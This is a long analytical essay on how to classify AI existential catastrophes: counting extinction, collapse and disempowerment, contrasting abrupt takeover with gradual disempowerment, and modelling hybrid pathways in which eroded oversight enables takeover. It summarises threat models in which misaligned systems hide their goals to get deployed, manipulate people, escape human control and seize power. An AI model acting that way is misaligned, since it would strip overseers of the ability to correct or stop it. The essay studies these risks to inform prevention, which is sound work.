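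To see how much this matters, suppose that 100 possible futures end in existential catastrophe, divided as follows.

| Lasting condition | Futures |
|---|---|
| No humans | 40 |
| Survivors with neither civilisation nor influence | 15 |
| Survivors without civilisation who still decide their own future | 5 |
| Survivors with civilisation but no influence | 40 |

Humans are extinct in 40 of these 100 futures. Human civilisation is permanently lost in 60, and human agency in 95. Adding these counts gives 195 catastrophes.

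Most of the excess comes from counting extinction three times. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a remedy by describing the disempowerment of surviving humans as the distinct, non-extinction form of agency loss. If disempowerment and collapse are counted only where humans survive, disempowerment falls from 95 futures to 55 and collapse from 60 to 20. The total is then 40 + 20 + 55 = 115, which is still too high because the 15 futures whose survivors have neither civilisation nor influence are counted as both collapse and disempowerment.

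One more rule is therefore needed to decide which category takes precedence. If collapse does, the counts are 40 extinctions, 20 collapses and 40 disempowerments. If disempowerment does, they are 40, 5 and 55. Both partitions add up to 100, so the choice is a matter of convenience. Giving collapse precedence has the advantage of matching Ord's order of questions. It also limits "permanent disempowerment" to what most people probably mean by it, a world that still works but that humans no longer steer.

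A partition must also specify when each future is classified. Suppose people lose all influence in 2060 and the AI systems in charge, which have no interest in keeping them alive, let them die out by 2300. This future would count as disempowerment if classified in 2100 but as extinction if classified in 2400. An analyst could classify each future by its condition when the loss became permanent or at some fixed date. Either rule works if everyone uses the same one, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against directly combining estimates that use different time horizons.

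### Does a takeover disempower people?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) questions the assumption that humans lose control if AI systems seize it. He includes disempowerment in his definition of takeover, so he asks whether AI systems that gained a great deal of power would disempower people, and in what sense.

Bales argues that one side's gain in power is always another's loss when it is power *over* someone, but not when it is power *to* do things. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, and the patients can do more too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, resources and technology help with almost any goal. That is power to do things, so arguing that humans must lose whatever power AI systems gain confuses the two meanings.

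Bales then distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they lack food, shelter or social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has lost its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Of the three, disenfranchisement is the closest to permanent disempowerment as an end state.

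AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales argues that the systems would have to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. He calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure it exists. Even within it, trade might take fewer resources than force, as it often does between countries, because people would fight back and might have other AI systems on their side.

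AI systems could also disempower people without controlling them, by taking the resources they need. This possibility depends on how far the systems' goals extend, but not on the Goldilocks zone. A system whose goal is to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute would need few resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might try to acquire as many resources as it can. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are extremely capable and have unlimited goals of this kind, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

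Bales's most useful example for classification is a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. People might have a flourishing society and govern themselves, but they would have no say in nearly everything civilisation went on to do. Bales regards humanity as largely disenfranchised in this future. He accepts that some people would refuse to call it disempowerment, and he thinks whether the term applies depends partly on whether the outcome is bad, which depends partly on whether the AI civilisation is a good one. I would add that people who care mainly about lives on Earth will probably disagree with people who care about humanity's long-term potential over whether a catastrophe has happened.

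A takeover may also be temporary. Bales notes that an AI system might disempower people only while it is passing through the Goldilocks zone, and leave them alone once it no longer needs them and they no longer threaten it. If people then recovered, the takeover wouldn't be an existential catastrophe.

Conversely, nearly everyone could lose their influence without AI systems seizing anything. If a dictator rules the world through obedient AI, one human still shapes civilisation, so humanity as a species is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, even though everyone else is powerless. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed among people for humanity to count as having it. Ord's scheme handles this case more easily, because a terrible and permanent regime is an unrecoverable dystopia whoever is in charge.

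### A process or a condition

"Disempowerment" can mean a process or a condition. Jedlička treats "gradual disempowerment" as a process and contrasts it with sudden takeover, a competing account of how things go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a condition, which a takeover is one way to reach.

The online essay *Levels of Doom* also uses "disempowerment" for a condition between extinction and "eutopia". In a eutopia, people have the resources and freedom to become transhuman if they want to, and there is no fixed limit on how much they can matter in the long run. A comfortable life as the AI systems' pets would not count as a eutopia.

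*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, uses "disempowerment" in a much narrower sense. It defines "situational disempowerment" as a user coming away with a distorted view of reality, or with value judgements or actions that aren't authentically their own. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might adopt a view under the assistant's influence without noticing. The definition concerns what happens to the user, not what the user is capable of, so someone disempowered in this sense one day could think perfectly well for themselves the next. A count of such conversations therefore doesn't measure how close humanity is to losing control for good.

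Confusing disempowerment as a process with disempowerment as an end state can lead to a wrong estimate of total risk. Suppose an analyst gives takeover and disempowerment a probability of 10% each. If disempowerment means a gradual process, the two are separate routes, and the total could be close to 20%. If it means the end state, it might already include every takeover, and the total could be as low as 10%. Readers can't tell from the figures alone which meaning the analyst intended.

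Gradual disempowerment can end in extinction if it eventually deprives people of land and energy. Such a case belongs under "disempowerment" in one scheme and "extinction" in the other. As with delegation, the process can also stop before the loss becomes permanent.

"Doom" causes similar trouble, because some people use it to mean extinction and others include disempowerment. *Levels of Doom* gives the example of arguments that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A critic may reply that AI systems would care about humans at least enough to keep some alive. Even if this is right, many of the original arguments still suggest that humans would lose control. The essay also observes that many people already feel disempowered and are doing fine, which makes permanent disempowerment sound harmless. But this compares an individual with a species, and humanity as a whole has nearly all the influence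 over the future today, even though one voter has very little.

### One ending, two routes

In one hypothetical future, misaligned AI systems seize control within a week in 2045. Their goals don't include harming people, so they keep everyone fed and make every important decision themselves. In another, people hand over their jobs, then the management of companies, then most of government, and by 2070 AI systems have the same role without anyone having been attacked. In both futures, people still hold elections, but these decide only minor matters, such as where to put a new park.

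Classifying by pathway separates these futures, since one is an abrupt takeover and the other a slow erosion. Classifying by end state groups them together as permanent disempowerment, provided that people can't regain control in either. Grouping them seems right for judging how bad the result is, because from 2070 onwards people in both worlds have lost the same thing for the same length of time. A seizure may wrong people in a way that a voluntary handover doesn't, but this affects who is to blame rather than how much of the future is lost.

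The condition that there be no way back is hard to check. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a description of the world at one moment can't establish that a loss is irreversible, because similar losses may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another. The systems that seized control in 2045 would presumably defend their position. In the slow case, there may be no system trying to keep people out, and a determined majority might still be able to take back the courts and ministries. If so, the slow case doesn't belong in the category yet, even though daily life looks the same in both worlds. How a world reached its end state may therefore be the best evidence of whether that state is permanent, even though it isn't part of the end state's definition.

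Prevention depends even more on the route. A firework accident and untreated glaucoma can both leave someone blind, with much the same needs afterwards, but goggles would have prevented only the accident and regular eye tests only the glaucoma. Better testing of AI systems' goals and a reliable way to shut them down might have stopped the takeover of 2045, but they would have done little about a handover in which every system did what its users asked. Preventing the handover would have required people to keep some decisions for themselves over several decades, at some sacrifice. A government that knows only that the chance of permanent disempowerment is 10% can judge how seriously to take the problem, but not which of these measures to fund.

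## Describing a scenario by several properties at once

"Abrupt" and "slow" each describe a whole pathway, but parts of a pathway can move at different speeds. AI capabilities can jump or improve steadily. People can lose control in a week or over decades, and if they then die out, that can also be quick or slow. In Kasirzadeh's examples, these speeds go together, along with the number of systems and their goals. The paperclip maximiser is a single system with a single goal, and it becomes powerful and takes over quickly. In MISTER, many systems with different purposes do damage over years. "Decisive" and "accumulative" therefore each refer to a set of properties, which other well-known scenarios combine differently.

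Five properties matter most here: how fast AI capabilities grow, how fast people lose control, how many AI systems end up in charge, what goals those systems have, and whether there is a point of no return. Andrew Critch combines two of them in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), sorting scenarios by whether AI takes off slowly or fast and whether it produces one superpower ("unipolar") or several ("multipolar").

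Scenarios that otherwise look alike can differ in the AI system's goal. In outer misalignment, the system pursues exactly the objective its developers trained it on, but that objective is a poor stand-in for what they wanted. In inner misalignment, the system picks up some other goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown. The goal can affect when the system seizes control, so the five properties are distinct but not independent. A system whose goal is to make things look good to people can't openly seize control until it can fake the evidence, while one with an unrelated goal can act as soon as people can't stop it.

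### A fast start and a slow end

In Critch's "flash economy", a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use it to build organisations that run themselves, arrange business deals by email and take a cut of the profits. There are five of these organisations by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60. By Day 90, many can predict how human institutions will behave. By Day 150, they have deals with almost every major company. They build free houses, give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise object, and steer the news so that people see the organisations favourably.

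In the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day until its materials run out. With unlimited materials, one factory would become more than 7,000 within five days. To avoid a war, the three organisations divide the planet and the space above it between them. By the time people are certain that the organisations' aims threaten human survival, the factories are too well defended to stop. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then gradually run out until nobody can survive.

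The jump in capabilities takes a few months, people lose control over the course of a year or two, and extinction follows gradually. The scenario involves almost no battles. The organisations use armed drones to pressure some heads of state into giving up nuclear weapons, but they get nearly everything else they want through trade.

Critch also tells a slower version, the "production web", in which companies automate their management because those that don't fall behind. Humanity dies in the same way, and the closing sentence is the same. The ending also stays the same in variants where engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or where banks automate themselves and stay in business. Critch explains that competitive pressure can produce the same result whichever company or system takes each step, much as a group walking to a restaurant still gets there if someone briefly wanders off.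 He wrote the stories to illustrate this point, so their shared ending isn't evidence that speed makes no difference. A slower version would give regulators more time, for example. But the stories show that the speed of capability growth doesn't determine the speed of the final stage.

### Losing control on no particular day

In Paul Christiano's scenario "What failure looks like, part 1", AI systems improve slowly, without a sudden jump, and spread through policing, manufacturing and the running of companies. Their developers train them on what is easy to measure, such as reported crimes, reported life satisfaction and wealth on paper. A policing system might then lower the number of reported crimes partly by making crimes harder to report. People notice and correct some of the errors, but the systems' goals keep gaining influence over the future. In the end, humans may survive with very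 little control.

This scenario has the same pace and number of systems as gradual disempowerment. It differs in the systems' goals, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment works even if every system does exactly what its user wants.

Christiano's scenario has no discrete point at which the loss becomes irreversible, but this doesn't mean that people can always reverse it. Suppose the chance that they could regain control falls by five percentage points a year, from 100% to zero over 20 years, and the expected value of the future falls in proportion. The catastrophe has then happened by year 10 under Greaves's 50% threshold and by year 18 under her 90% one. Neither year looks different from the one before it. An analyst should therefore record the point of no return as having no identifiable date, which is a weaker claim than saying there isn't one. (Part 2 of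 Christiano's account adds an abrupt failure, which makes it a hybrid pathway.)

### Slow growth with one winner

In a "soft takeoff", AI progress is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, so a century's worth of change would take one to ten years. It counts as slow only because there is no sudden jump.

A soft takeoff begins with many developers improving their systems at similar rates. In one version, a single system then pulls ahead until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough to dominate the world completely, and uses it to defeat everyone else. Growth is steady throughout, but the loss of control can be sudden, and a world with many powerful systems ends up with one in charge. "Decisive" has yet another meaning here because it describes an ability, which its holder may be too cautious or too ethical to use,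 or may try to use and fail.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued for this possibility in 2019. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for world domination during the Industrial Revolution, so a three-year lead should be enough if progress is ten times faster. He added that leads of up to three years are reasonably common. He later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

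Kokotajlo's mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a rival is 90 ideas behind and discovers 30 a year, which puts it three years behind. If everyone starts working ten times faster, the rival can find those 90 ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 900 ideas, which is hard to build if most of its progress comes from public discoveries that its rivals can use too. Kokotajlo concluded that in such a case, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He still thought a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. The scenario is therefore less likely than he first argued, but it is coherent, so a classification needs to include it.

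### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Capability growth | Loss of control | Systems in charge | Their goals | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Sudden | Sudden | One | As many paperclips as possible | Once it is too capable for people to stop |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Over a year or two, followed by gradual extinction | Several | Production and trade | Before people are certain of the danger |
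| What failure looks like, part 1 | Steady | Gradual | Many | Good scores on flawed measures | No identifiable date |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | Steady, though very fast | Can be sudden | One, after a period with many | Any misaligned goal | Once it can defeat all opposition |

The paperclip maximiser has every property in the decisive bundle. Part 1 comes close to the accumulative bundle but lacks the triggering event that Kasirzadeh's definition requires. The other two scenarios mix the bundles. The flash economy has sudden growth and several systems, while the soft takeoff has steady growth and one winner. Calling the flash economy either decisive or accumulative would mean ignoring some of its properties.

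Some properties also change as a scenario unfolds. In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues map scenarios by whether a single system dominates and whether AI acts autonomously or as part of a "man-machine system", such as a corporation that uses AI to increase its profits. On this map, today's world has many systems and little AI autonomy. From there, one company or state might use AI to dominate the world, then rely increasingly on the AI's decisions until its human leaders are figureheads. O'Connell and colleagues call this a "takeover from within".

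They expect the various paths to end with a single misaligned AI in charge, because an AI that improves faster than its rivals eventually has nothing to gain from cooperating with them. If they are right, the agreement to divide the planet in the flash economy would only be temporary. Kokotajlo's correction is a reason to doubt them, since a leader that relies mostly on shared ideas would struggle to stay far ahead. Either way, a profile has to specify a date, because "many systems" could be true of a soft takeoff in its first year but no longer true by its fifth.

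### Seven dimensions without a clock

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six catastrophic risks using seven dimensions. Two of the risks are sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse or accident | Variable | Unintentional |
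| Competency | AI succeeding at something people don't want, or failing at something they do | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Risk from humans, from AI or from both | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | A direct causal chain, or one with feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to third parties as well | Internalised | Internalised |
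| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order | Variable |

(These are the values in Chin's detailed profiles. The paper's summary table instead lists gradual loss of control as competent and first-order.)

The seven dimensions do not include speed, even though Chin names both risks after it. Judged by these dimensions alone, the flash economy looks more like gradual loss of control, because several agents interact and their effects feed on one another. A soft takeoff in which one AI defeats everybody looks more like sudden loss of control. In both cases, the speed of capability growth suggests the opposite classification.

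Chin's historical comparison for gradual loss of control also has a fast part and a slow part. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion. A single large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading algorithms. The automated trading that made the crash possible had spread over years. Chin's definition of gradual loss of control includes a triggering event, as Kasirzadeh's definition of accumulative risk does, but the pathway Chin then draws is gradual disempowerment, which doesn't need a trigger.

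The scheme also has no dimension for reversibility. Chin compares sudden loss of control to the 1973 coup in Chile, which ended 46 years of democratic rule and led to 17 years of military dictatorship. A permanent AI takeover could therefore have the same profile as a dictatorship that ended. This isn't an error, since the scheme covers catastrophes in general, but anyone using it for existential risk would have to add the end state separately.

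"Internalised" is also a strange description of a takeover that kills everyone, including people who never used AI. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. The dimensions are mainly meant to match risks with precautions. For example, testing models' capabilities helps with risks from competent AI, and mapping how agents interact helps with multi-agent risks. A regulator can therefore use the scheme without first deciding whether a scenario is decisive or accumulative.

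### Origin, scaling and endgame

A profile can also divide a catastrophe into stages. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg distinguish origin (how a disaster starts), scaling (how it becomes global) and endgame (how it reaches everyone). The defence is prevention at the first stage, response at the second and resilience at the third.

A disaster may have a natural origin or be caused by people. If a small group causes it, it is unseen if nobody involved foresaw the harm, an accident if they foresaw the harm but didn't intend it, and malicious if they intended it. The corresponding classes for large groups are latent, commons and conflict. In the scaling stage, a disaster is large if it is already global before anyone can respond, leveraged if it grows in a few big steps, and cascading if it grows in many smaller ones. In the endgame, it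 can kill people directly by being everywhere, by travelling with them or by deliberately hunting them down. It can also kill them indirectly by ruining their habitat or removing a capability they need to survive in the long run.

Each risk gets one class for its origin, one for how it scales and one for how it ends. An AI that unexpectedly improves itself and kills people to stop them from interfering has an unseen origin, scales through leverage and ends through the actions of a deliberate agent. Two nuclear wars can be classed differently. A war that starts with a false alarm and causes a fatal nuclear winter is classed as accident, leverage and habitat, while one that grows out of a conventional war and leaves civilisation unable to recover is classed as conflict, leverage and capability.

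The flash economy would plausibly have an unseen origin, cascading spread and a habitat endgame. These labels separate its surprising start from its slow end. Part 1 of Christiano's account is harder to classify. Its origin is latent or commons, depending on whether people understand the danger, but if humans survive it has no endgame, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cover only extinction.

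They also turn the stages into a probability. Let *c* be the chance that a risk causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The chance of extinction from that risk is then

p = c × g × e.

If *c* is 20%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 10%, then *p* is 1%. Halving any of the three halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one we can halve the most times with a given budget. The formula applies to one risk at a time, so adding up the results for several risks can still count the same extinction twice.

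This scheme can account for slow deterioration without treating it as a separate catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such things risk factors, and count gradual changes in the structure of society among them. In their aviation example, a terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became too crowded for planes to use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two planes then collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. The congestion killed nobody by itself, but it disabled a safeguard. Similarly, weaker oversight of AI might raise *g* from 10% to 50%, making extinction five times as likely if *c* and *e* stayed the same.

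### What a full profile costs

A profile can describe a mixed case without forcing it into one type, but it creates many categories. If each of the five properties in the scenario table had only two values, there would be 2⁵ = 32 profiles. The stages of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 combinations. Chin's seven dimensions, six with two values and one with three, allow 192. Many of these combinations would be empty or absurd, and nobody has the evidence to assign a probability to each of the rest.

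Leaving some values open reduces the number of categories but can make them overlap. Chin's summary lists cyber offence as intentional and leaves open whether humans or AI carry it out. It lists sudden loss of control as coming from AI and leaves the intent open. The other five values are identical, so a deliberate attack by a single AI could fit both. Chin doesn't claim that the six risks are exhaustive and gives them no probabilities. Someone who assigned each risk a probability and summed them would count that attack twice.

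The same thing happens when an analyst takes one property from each of two dimensions. In Critch's "flash war", two countries set up systems that retaliate automatically against any attack, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. An analyst could call this an accident and also blame the arrangement in which each country deters the other with annihilation. Critch points out that the two labels aren't mutually exclusive. A list with separate probabilities for "accidents" and "structural risks" would include the flash war under both.

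To see the effect on a total, suppose that 100 possible futures end in an AI catastrophe, divided by two of the properties.

| | One system in charge | Several systems in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden capability jump | 30 | 20 |
| Steady growth | 10 | 40 |

As with the house fires, adding the 50 "fast" catastrophes to the 60 "multipolar" ones double-counts the 20 futures that are both, which are the ones that resemble the flash economy. It also leaves out the 10 in which steady growth produces a single winner.

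An analyst can keep a profile short by including only the properties that would change a decision. The number of systems matters to someone designing a shutdown procedure, and the speed of capability growth matters to someone deciding how long a law can take to pass. Estimating the combinations before reporting totals is still worthwhile, because readers can add them together to make broader categories but can't recover them from the totals alone. A reader who knows only the totals of 50 and 60 can work out that between 10 and 50 futures have both properties, but not that the number is 20.

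## Hybrid pathways: eroded oversight followed by abrupt takeover

In a hybrid pathway, slow erosion and an abrupt event both contribute to the catastrophe. Usually oversight erodes, meaning that people gradually lose the practical ability to check, correct and stop what AI systems do. The case of the companies that delegated their safety checks is a hybrid pathway because their earlier safeguards would have stopped the takeover. But erosion can also come before a takeover without contributing to it, so the order of events isn't enough to identify a hybrid. Similarly, a profile can record that a scenario has a slow part and a fast part without showing how one affects the other.

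### Four relations between erosion and takeover

In the standard hybrid case, the erosion of oversight makes a takeover possible or more likely. Suppose power companies let AI systems run the electricity grid and, over ten years, close the control rooms where engineers used to run it by hand. If the systems then stop obeying instructions, the engineers have no way to step in.

delegation → weaker oversight → successful takeover → catastrophe

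Erosion and takeover can also share a cause. Suppose two AI companies are racing to release new systems. To save time, each cuts back on human review and skips the tests that would have revealed its system's unintended goals. One of the systems then seizes control in a way that human reviewers would have missed anyway. Competition caused both the loss of oversight and the takeover, but the loss of oversight didn't help the takeover.

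competition → weaker oversight

competition → untested system → takeover → catastrophe

Sometimes the abrupt event comes first and speeds up the erosion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that escalates a military conflict until both sides bomb each other. The devastation would be great, but people could probably contain it. Suppose both governments then decide that human officers react too slowly, and hand air defence, and later most emergency planning, to AI systems. The systems keep these roles after the emergency ends, and within twenty years people have permanently lost control.

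limited disaster → emergency delegation → weaker oversight → gradual loss of control → catastrophe

A takeover can also interrupt an erosion of human influence that would have ended in catastrophe anyway. Suppose people are on course to lose all their influence permanently by 2070, but in 2050 a laboratory builds a system so capable that it would have defeated humanity even with oversight at full strength.

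erosion → permanent disempowerment in 2070 (which the takeover pre-empts)

new system → takeover in 2050 → catastrophe

The grid and air defence examples are hybrid pathways because the erosion and the abrupt event both contribute to the catastrophe. In the race and laboratory examples the erosion contributes nothing, so strictly speaking these are abrupt catastrophes in a world where oversight happens to be weak. The relations can also combine. For example, a race between companies might produce a dangerous system and also weaken the oversight that would otherwise have stopped it.

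Erosion of oversight can look more dangerous than it is when it shares a cause with takeover. The table shows 200 invented futures in which the chance of a takeover depends only on how intensely AI companies compete.

| | Oversight eroded | Oversight intact |
|---|---|---|
| Intense competition | 80 futures, 16 takeovers | 20 futures, 4 takeovers |
| Little competition | 20 futures, 1 takeover | 80 futures, 4 takeovers |
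| All futures | 100 futures, 17 takeovers | 100 futures, 8 takeovers |

Restoring oversight would prevent none of the takeovers, even though they are about twice as common where oversight has eroded. The takeover rate is 20% throughout the first row and 5% throughout the second, whether or not oversight has eroded. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one pathway, but the effect on total risk also depends on alternative routes and shared weaknesses.

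In one account of permanent disempowerment, people transfer important authority to AI, lose meaningful agency, and then lose every realistic way of getting it back. A takeover could cause the last step. If people had handed over most decisions but could still use the courts and the army to take them back, a system that seized both institutions in a week would make the loss permanent.

### More attempts and more successes

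Erosion can raise the risk of takeover in two ways, because

P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Closing the grid's control rooms affects the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. Suppose that with good oversight the chance of an attempt is 10% and the chance that it succeeds is 20%, which gives a 2% chance of takeover. If weaker oversight raises the chance of success to 60%, the chance of takeover triples to 6%. If weaker oversight also doubles the chance of an attempt, the chance of takeover rises to 12%.

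A takeover attempt might become more likely because AI systems with unintended goals have less reason to cooperate once people can no longer stop them. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes this change in a hypothetical AI called Alex. After deployment, many copies of Alex rapidly advance technology and transform the world. People keep rewarding Alex when things broadly appear to be going well, but they understand and control less and less of what it does. At first, Alex can best achieve most goals by giving people roughly what they want, with some manipulation where it can get away with it, but this stops being true once people have lost enough control.

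A takeover does not necessarily require eroded oversight. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that almost any one of the factors he discussed could be absent and some risk would remain, though each factor makes the situation worse. He agreed with an audience member that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human work went into each deployment. On this view, eroded oversight usually makes a takeover more likely but is necessary only in some cases.

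### A whimper and then a bang

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) presents an early version of the hybrid case. Its first part is the slow loss of control through flawed measures described above. People can correct the errors until the work becomes too complicated for them. They then automate it, but the automated systems also optimize for easily measured goals. Countries that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, partly because everyone is getting richer.

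The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training tests a huge number of behaviors and keeps the ones that score well. An influence-seeking system has a reason to score well, because good scores get it deployed, so its developers may be unable to tell it apart from one that shares their goals. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He finds it somewhat reassuring that training changes systems gradually, because they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to pursue influence this way. But he thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

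To suppress AI systems that seek influence, people need to understand those systems better than the systems understand the people checking them. Once AI is more sophisticated than humans, the checkers have to be AI as well, and training could lead some of them to seek influence too.

At first, the influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with its customers' money. Eventually, people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. From then on, the systems have more to gain from the influence they could hold after a catastrophe than from continued cooperation.

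Christiano expects the catastrophe to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong in response, which makes the disturbance worse and pushes other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained in. Frightened people also make mistakes. This might resemble the collapse of any complicated system, except that powerful influence-seeking AI remains afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of it. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and the automated army ignores it. They try to respond, but they have to rely on the same kind of automated systems to do so.

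Christiano calls the slow part going out "with a whimper" and the sudden part going out "with a bang". The two could be related in several of the ways described above. The slow part makes recovery harder, because people would need the police, ministries and armies that they have already automated. This is the standard hybrid relation. But the two parts also share a cause, since the widespread use of machine learning produces both the flawed measures and the influence-seeking systems. And since the slow part could end in a permanent loss of control without any sudden failure, the sudden part might only bring that loss about sooner. Christiano writes that the problems will interact, but he doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. He also notes that any precise story of a catastrophe will be unlikely.

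His account assumes that society has had time to adopt AI broadly. He thinks that if AI improved fast enough, the same basic problems would arise inside a single AI laboratory instead of across the world.

### Sitting on a powder keg

*The Loss of Control Playbook* offers a more general model. Society first enters a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could soon get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control. Usually people bring this about by giving AI systems more permissions and more sensitive work because they benefit from doing so, though an AI system might also acquire the access without their approval. Then a catalyst, either misalignment or a malfunction such as an unforeseen software failure, sets off the loss of control. In this model, loss of control requires both the vulnerability and the catalyst.

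The model includes a long wait, during which an AI system might be gathering resources or safeguards might be holding it back, and people may not know which. *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls this condition "suspended" loss of control and speculates that most pathways out of a state of vulnerability eventually end in actual loss of control.

Whether a disaster eventually becomes almost certain depends on how its yearly chance changes. If the chance is 5% in every year of vulnerability, the total chance is 40% after ten years and 64% after twenty, and it keeps approaching certainty. But if people learn from experience and halve the yearly chance each year, the total never reaches 10%. The chance may not fall so steadily, because every change to an AI system or its use creates a new risk, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*. The paper also acknowledges that good enough testing, oversight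 and control might prevent the disaster indefinitely.

This is the closest published model of the standard hybrid case, but it differs in three ways. In the model, society can become vulnerable without any weakening of oversight, because AI becomes more capable while the safeguards stay the same. A malfunction need not involve an AI takeover. "Loss of control" also includes disasters that people could contain, though with heavy losses, so a high chance of it doesn't imply an equally high chance of existential catastrophe.

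### Does gradual disempowerment raise the risk of takeover?

Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as a danger even without a takeover. Raymond Douglas, who wrote the paper with Kulveit and others, later said in an online discussion that the relationship between the two "isn't very fleshed-out in the paper". He added that a good part of his own interest in gradual disempowerment comes from thinking that it increases takeover risk. He compared it to races between AI developers, which increase the risk in a similar but less general way. (He also warned that his co-authors might not agree with everything he wrote.)

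Douglas was answering a reader who thought the dynamics described in the paper would more probably concentrate power in human hands, or lead to trouble with plainly misaligned AI. The reader expected AI developers to be able to prevent outrageous lying, societies to refuse AI systems strong property rights until they could trust them, and countries to avoid a war that might destroy humanity. Douglas replied that people could become seriously disempowered without any of these protections fully failing, since competition might lead them to hand over decisions in practice while keeping the legal rights. The reader agreed that if one of the protections failed, the feedback loops described in the paper would make it hard to restore.

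*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that everyone could be disempowered even if AI is well aligned, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and the machines, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Most citizens might lose their influence, but it is harder to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. These leaders would have strong reason to avoid competing themselves out of power, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

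It also questions whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment during gradual disempowerment. If they were fairly trustworthy, they might solve the remaining alignment problems. If they were sabotaging the work, this would be the familiar danger of AI systems seeking power.

These are good objections to treating gradual disempowerment as a separate risk, but they are weaker against Douglas's claim about takeovers. A hybrid pathway already assumes that some AI systems are misaligned, so the question is whether those systems would be more dangerous after people had handed over their jobs, companies and ministries. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that without a solution to alignment, competition would push people to rely on misaligned AI, and that their wealth and formal authority would then protect them much less. Gradual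 disempowerment could therefore explain why a takeover succeeds, even if misalignment is the reason AI systems attempt it.

Concentrated power could make an AI takeover either harder or easier. If a few dozen people held nearly all remaining control, they could agree on safeguards more easily than eight billion could. But a misaligned system would also have fewer people to deceive or displace, and the public might no longer be able to resist. Neither side of the exchange works out which effect is larger.

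### Human review at AI companies

The best evidence of eroding oversight comes from inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their use of AI agents, which carry out extended tasks with little supervision. It defines "handoff" as the gradual delegation of AI research and development to these agents, including doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, though no system could yet develop its successor entirely alone.

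AI agents now do most of the routine work. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic, which reported when announcing its latest models in November 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code the company adopted. They also cite the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, which found that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the results.

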